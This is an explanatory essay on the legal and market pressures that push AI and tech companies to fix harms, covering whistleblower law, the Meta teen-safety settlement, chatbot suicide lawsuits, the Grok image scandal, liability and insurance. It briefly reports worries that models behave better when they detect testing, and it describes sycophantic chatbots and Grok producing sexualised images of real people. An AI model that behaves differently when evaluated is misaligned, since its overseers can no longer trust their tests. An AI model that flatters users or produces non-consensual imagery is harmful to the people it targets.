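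The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 and that has not become law, would close several of these gaps nationwide. It would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Employees couldn't sign these rights away, and a successful claimant could get their job back and double back pay. Someone reporting finding B might qualify by showing a danger to public health, but a report of finding C would usually qualify only if it involved a breach of federal law.

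#### Whether rewards help

Protection at best restores an employee's position, but a reward can leave them better off. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, typically 15% to 30%. Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared health care, where such rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, with other industries. They found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere, and they found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits. The gap is large, although health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

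Some evidence also suggests that rewards prevent wrongdoing. Since 2010 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) estimated that the programme made fraud 12% to 22% less likely at companies newly exposed to it, relative to companies where similar incentives already existed.

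Copying this for AI would require larger penalties. Thirty percent of California's $1 million maximum is $300,000, which wouldn't tempt a researcher with millions of dollars in company shares. The same share of a $600 million EU fine would be $180 million, which is more than anyone would need, so a European scheme could offer far less than 30%. A reward could also do harm if it led staff to delay reporting a problem until it became a punishable violation. Paying more to people who had first reported the problem internally could limit this.

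#### The fears about unreleased models

In November 2026 Axios reported on arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic about their most powerful models, which the public can't use. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises the story, which drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the discussions. Some researchers think people can keep control of much stronger models, while others want to pause training now. One worry is that models can tell when someone is testing them and behave better than they otherwise would. In response, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

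The interviews are good evidence that many staff are worried, but not that any particular model is dangerous. Outsiders can't test the models, and the insiders who can test them disagree. The staff's concerns also fit poorly with incident laws, because a belief that a model is unsafe to release isn't an incident. The nearest legal channel is the confidential summary of internal risks that large developers send to California. If a summary is misleading, SB 53 protects a member of the safety team who reports it to the attorney general, but not for telling a reporter.

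## Liability, regulators and customers

A company can lose nothing even after it publishes a finding or an employee leaks it. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, raises L, the company's own loss in the fixing inequality. It does this well only if victims can trace the harm to the product, the company has enough money to pay, the damages roughly match the harm, and payment comes soon enough to affect the company's decision about whether to fix the problem.

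Suppose a chatbot does $100 million of harm a year and a fix would cost $30 million. Victims can prove 60% of the harm, courts award 70% of what they prove, and the company pays five years later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that payment is worth about $26 million today, which is less than the cost of the fix, so the company leaves the problem alone. No single shortfall is extreme, but together they reduce the company's liability to about a quarter of the harm. A company with only $20 million in assets would have even less reason to act, because it can't lose more than it has.

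Courts can make up for harm that some victims fail to prove by awarding more to those who succeed. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell argued that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay. If that chance is 60%, each award should be about 1.67 times the harm. Larger awards don't help when the company can't pay them.

### The states' case against Meta

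Meta could pay a judgment, but the states' case against it took years to reach trial. In 2021 newspapers reported on its internal research into Instagram's effects on teenagers, and state attorneys general began an investigation. Twenty-nine states sued in 2023. Meta failed to get the case dismissed in 2024, and in June 2026 it failed to end the case before trial, according to the California Attorney General (2026). The trial began in Oakland on 18 August.

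The states said Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, knew of the risks and hid them from the public. They also accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta denied the allegations. Former employee Arturo Béjar testified that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta acknowledged publicly (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). The states then questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a safety feature he had promoted but few teenagers used.

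The next day, 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the agreement that day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Some reports give a total of $18 billion because they include Texas's separate settlement of more than $1 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains.

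The states avoided two common obstacles. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the states sued over Meta's own designs and statements. And a claim that a company misled consumers generally doesn't require proof that the product caused a particular child's depression. Individual families do have to prove that kind of causal link. In a separate case in Los Angeles, a jury found that Meta's negligent design had contributed to one girl's mental health problems and awarded $4.2 million against the company, which is appealing. Rossini (2026) points out in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that thousands of similar claims are pending.

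The maximum payment averages $1.71 billion a year. Fortune (2026) gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $200.97 billion and its net income as $60.46 billion, so the average annual payment would equal 0.85% of 2025 revenue, or 2.8% of profit. Only about $12 billion of the total is guaranteed, which averages 0.6% of 2025 revenue per year.

The settlement looked larger in Meta's quarterly accounts. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports a charge of $9.89 billion, 43% of what operating profit would have been without it. The charge is smaller than the guaranteed sum, possibly because Meta will pay over ten years. Ten equal yearly payments totaling $12 billion would be worth about $9.7 billion today at a discount rate of 4%.

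Meta's shares rose about 1% after the settlement was announced, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2026). The rise suggests that investors had feared a worse outcome, but it doesn't show that the settlement was cheap. Meta had said the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts considered that figure unlikely or even impossible, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Nobody outside Meta knows how much it earned from the features in dispute, so outsiders can't tell from the settlement whether breaking the rules would have been profitable.

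Some penalties arrive even later. In October 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case, and Meta plans to appeal (Katz, 2026, *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Fine in Cambridge Analytica Privacy Case*). The underlying scandal is nearly ten years old (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta ordered to cough up $25 billion in New Mexico privacy case*), so many of the people responsible may have moved on long ago. If the penalty survives, one state will have won more than 47 states did together.

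### Whether the money or the changes matter more

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the product changes. The table shows the main changes and their weaknesses.

| What Meta must do for users under 18 | Weak point |
|---|---|
| Limit use to two hours a day and block it from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits | Meta has committed to these limits for only five years |
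| Hide the number of likes | The change may have little effect on how much teenagers use the apps |
| Offer a feed that isn't personalised | Teenagers have to switch it on |
| Respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours | A quick response may not solve the problem |
| Accept yearly checks by an independent auditor | The checks last five years, and the states must keep the reports confidential |

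The fourth requirement gives Meta a deadline for triage, which AI developers mostly lack for reports about their models' behaviour. The auditor also has better terms than many other auditors. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on the auditor, which can see internal documents and report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

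People involved in the litigation disagree about what worked. James Steyer of Common Sense Media said Meta's settlement proved that "the prospect of paying real money works". Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families suing social media companies, said the settlement "was never about the money" (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Kopp (2026), of the Center for Digital Democracy, argued that Meta would still earn its money from young people's attention and that "the penalty does not change that calculation".

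Kopp is largely right about the payments. Meta owes the guaranteed $12 billion whether teenagers spend one hour or five on Instagram next year, so that money gives it no reason to prefer one hour. The required changes directly affect teenagers' use of Instagram. But Meta agreed to those changes because a trial could have cost it much more, and other companies can now see what hiding a finding might cost them.

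Some of the changes were also cheap. Meta's internal tests suggested that hiding like counts would reduce its daily users by about 0.09%. If revenue fell in proportion, Meta would lose about $180 million a year, roughly a tenth of the maximum yearly payment. The actual loss would probably be smaller because the change applies only to teenagers. The time limits could cost much more, since Meta's advertising revenue depends on how much time people spend on its apps.

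Meta tried to reduce that cost by making part of the payment depend on its competitors. It owes about $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable restrictions and payments. Meta's own limits would then tighten to one hour a day and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta would give up less revenue (R) if its rivals were bound too, as in the earlier example of finding B. After the announcement, Snap's shares fell 8.4% and shares of YouTube's owner, Alphabet, fell 1.4%, so investors may have expected the rivals to bear some of the cost.

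The settlement also has drawbacks for the public. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that checking users' ages may require Meta to collect more data about everyone. Rossini adds that ending the trial kept some evidence about Meta's research out of public view. But a verdict for the states would have faced an appeal over Section 230, and families would have waited longer for any change.

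### The chatbot suits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the bots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

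Character.AI announced extra protections for minors when Garcia sued. In December 2024, days after two Texas families also sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers, although it must have begun that work earlier. In late October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. By then more families had sued, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and senators had proposed banning them for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for its decision.

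In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. Anyone who now brings a large claim against the original company may have to share its remaining assets with other creditors, so future victims may need to show that a richer company, such as Google, was also responsible.

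OpenAI can pay far more. The families suing it also often have better evidence than those suing social media companies, because the chats record what the product told the user. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They alleged that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without ending the conversations. If so, OpenAI had a finding about this user months before the lawsuit but no process for deciding what to do about it.

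On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls a week later and introduced them on 29 September. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to teenagers. In court, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

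Before the Raines sued, OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained, and on 4 August 2025, following reports of dependence and delusions, it had added reminders to take breaks. So the lawsuit can't explain everything OpenAI did for vulnerable users, but the controls that changed how teenagers could use the product came only after it was filed.

Courts have not settled who is responsible. Many of the private suits in California now form one coordinated proceeding, and families suing OpenAI over deaths were still in court in San Francisco in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The plaintiffs include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, accuses OpenAI of negligence in Mathias's death.

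State attorneys general have begun to use the approach that worked against Meta. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says the main claim is that OpenAI falsely promised safety. The states also cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement. This is the first large legal threat aimed at something like finding B, the flattering chatbot. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

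A developer can reduce its exposure to claims based on false promises by making its chatbot safer, but also by promising less or avoiding research that would contradict its promises. Product-defect claims like the Raines' don't depend on advertising in the same way.

### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's response to a scandal over its chatbot Grok shows the difference between public findings and official pressure over a period of days. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that people were getting Grok to alter photographs of women on X, xAI's social network, so that they appeared in underwear. The practice spread widely in late December, after X made it easier to edit images with Grok. Some of the pictures showed children.

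On 2 January 2026, Grok's account on X posted that xAI had found lapses in its safeguards and was urgently fixing them. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what a company is doing, and Reuters received an automated reply from xAI's press address that read "Legacy Media Lies". The same day, India's government gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted the company on 5 January.

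On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools in public replies to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, but it also made the tools a paid feature. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California opened one on 14 January, and the same day X announced that it would not let anyone, including subscribers, use Grok on X to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

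The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the new restrictions, it still altered many of their photographs, even when the reporters said that the person pictured hadn't agreed. X seems to have first fixed the public part of the problem, which regulators and journalists could most easily see.

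The table sets out what preceded the main changes at the three companies.

| Change | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Complaints from users |
| OpenAI adds break reminders, August 2025 | Reports of dependence and delusions |
| OpenAI adds parental controls, September 2025 | The Raines' lawsuit, five weeks earlier |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Several lawsuits, a federal inquiry and news reports |
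| X limits Grok's public image tools to subscribers, 9 January 2026 | News reports and demands from regulators |
| X announces a ban on undressing real people for everyone, 14 January 2026 | Two national bans and a formal UK investigation |

When only findings preceded a change, it was fairly cheap or easy to reverse. Changes that risked losing a whole group of users, or a popular feature, came after lawsuits or official action. These are famous cases, and companies may well make expensive changes that never attract attention. The order of events also can't prove what caused a change, since bad publicity usually leads to both lawsuits and fixes.

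### Who pays under new laws

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Liability is strict, but a victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence.

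The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds the evidence. A court can order the company to disclose it, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely. A company would therefore gain less by avoiding testing.

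The directive covers medically recognised psychological injury, so someone whose illness worsened because of the problem in finding B might have a claim. It does not cover privacy violations or discrimination on their own. The leaked chats in finding A would fall under data protection law, which also allows compensation. Claims over finding C, the worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect, would depend on discrimination law, and many of those affected would have no claim.

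A US case suggests how discrimination law might apply to a software company. After more than 100 job rejections, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes hiring software, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge let him argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software, and in 2025 allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants. If he wins, a developer whose model screens applicants will have a reason to look for problems like finding C. A chatbot that only gives worse advice in a dialect would carry much less legal risk.

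US legislators have proposed both increasing and reducing AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let victims sue AI developers under federal product liability law and stop developers from using contracts to waive those rights. Under a narrower California law, in effect since January 2026, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

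Illinois's SB 3444, as introduced, would instead protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, and must have published reports on its safety practices. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI retreated after a public backlash, and that Anthropic opposed the bill from the start, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

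Supporters of such limits argue that enormous, unpredictable damages could keep useful products off the market, and that developers need consistent rules across states. There is some evidence for the first point. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a surge in liability risk for companies that supplied materials for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply because the suppliers' risk also affected the firms that depended on them. Many companies similarly depend on a few AI models.

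But SB 3444 would reduce liability for the disasters where it is already too small, since no developer could pay for all the damage. Publishing a report is also a weak condition for this protection, because a developer can publish a thorough report and then carelessly release a dangerous model. The US has limited liability for nuclear accidents since 1957, but in return it requires plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for victims. A similar exchange would make more sense for AI than limited liability alone.

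The bill might not make developers less afraid to record risks, because victims would have to prove recklessness instead of negligence, and a written warning that managers ignored would be among the best evidence of recklessness.

### What business customers ask for

Business customers made security profitable partly by requiring documentation of it. A company that sells software to a bank or hospital often has to show a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses its security controls, or a certificate for ISO 27001, an international security standard. Without one, it may lose the sale, so its managers can estimate how much revenue depends on security work before any breach occurs.

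The closest equivalent for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI risks. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division are among the companies certified under it. The standard requires a company to have a process for identifying and handling risks, including risks to the people its systems affect. It sets no minimum score for the model's answers. A developer could know about findings B and C and still meet the standard, as long as it had assessed them and recorded a decision to accept them.

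A large customer can put conditions on a model's answers as well as on its security. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and agencies have since had to write these principles into contracts. Both terms are open to political interpretation, so the order is a poor template for a neutral standard.

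Business customers that could be liable themselves would probably be the first to ask for a dialect test. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An employer that screens applicants with AI has a similar reason to ask its supplier about finding C. Contracts are less likely to address flattery, because a business that earns more when people keep chatting may even prefer it, and individual users rarely negotiate terms.

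### What insurers will cover

Insurance can turn a remote loss into a yearly cost that managers see. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a $50 million claim. An insurer would charge at least $1 million a year. If a fix halved the chance and the insurer could verify this, the premium could fall by $500,000. A fix that cost $300,000 a year would then pay for itself even if nobody ever sued. Many insurers already require basic protections, such as a second login step, before they will cover a company against cyberattacks.

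Insurers have few past AI claims to learn from, so they can't easily tell a 2% risk from a 6% risk. They also rely on most of their customers not having losses in the same year, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of companies at once.

Many insurers have therefore tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be less than 2% of Meta's maximum payment to the states.

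Some insurers sell cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering AI liability policies with backing from Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with a standard and testing for AI agents, much as cyber insurers combine cover with security requirements. It is too early to tell whether these products reduce harm.

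An insurance exclusion doesn't necessarily weaken a company's incentive to fix a problem. A rich developer without insurance bears the whole loss and may become more careful, while a small one may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. Insurers respond to the claims they expect to pay, so they have little reason to ask about finding C until people can win damages for getting worse answers.
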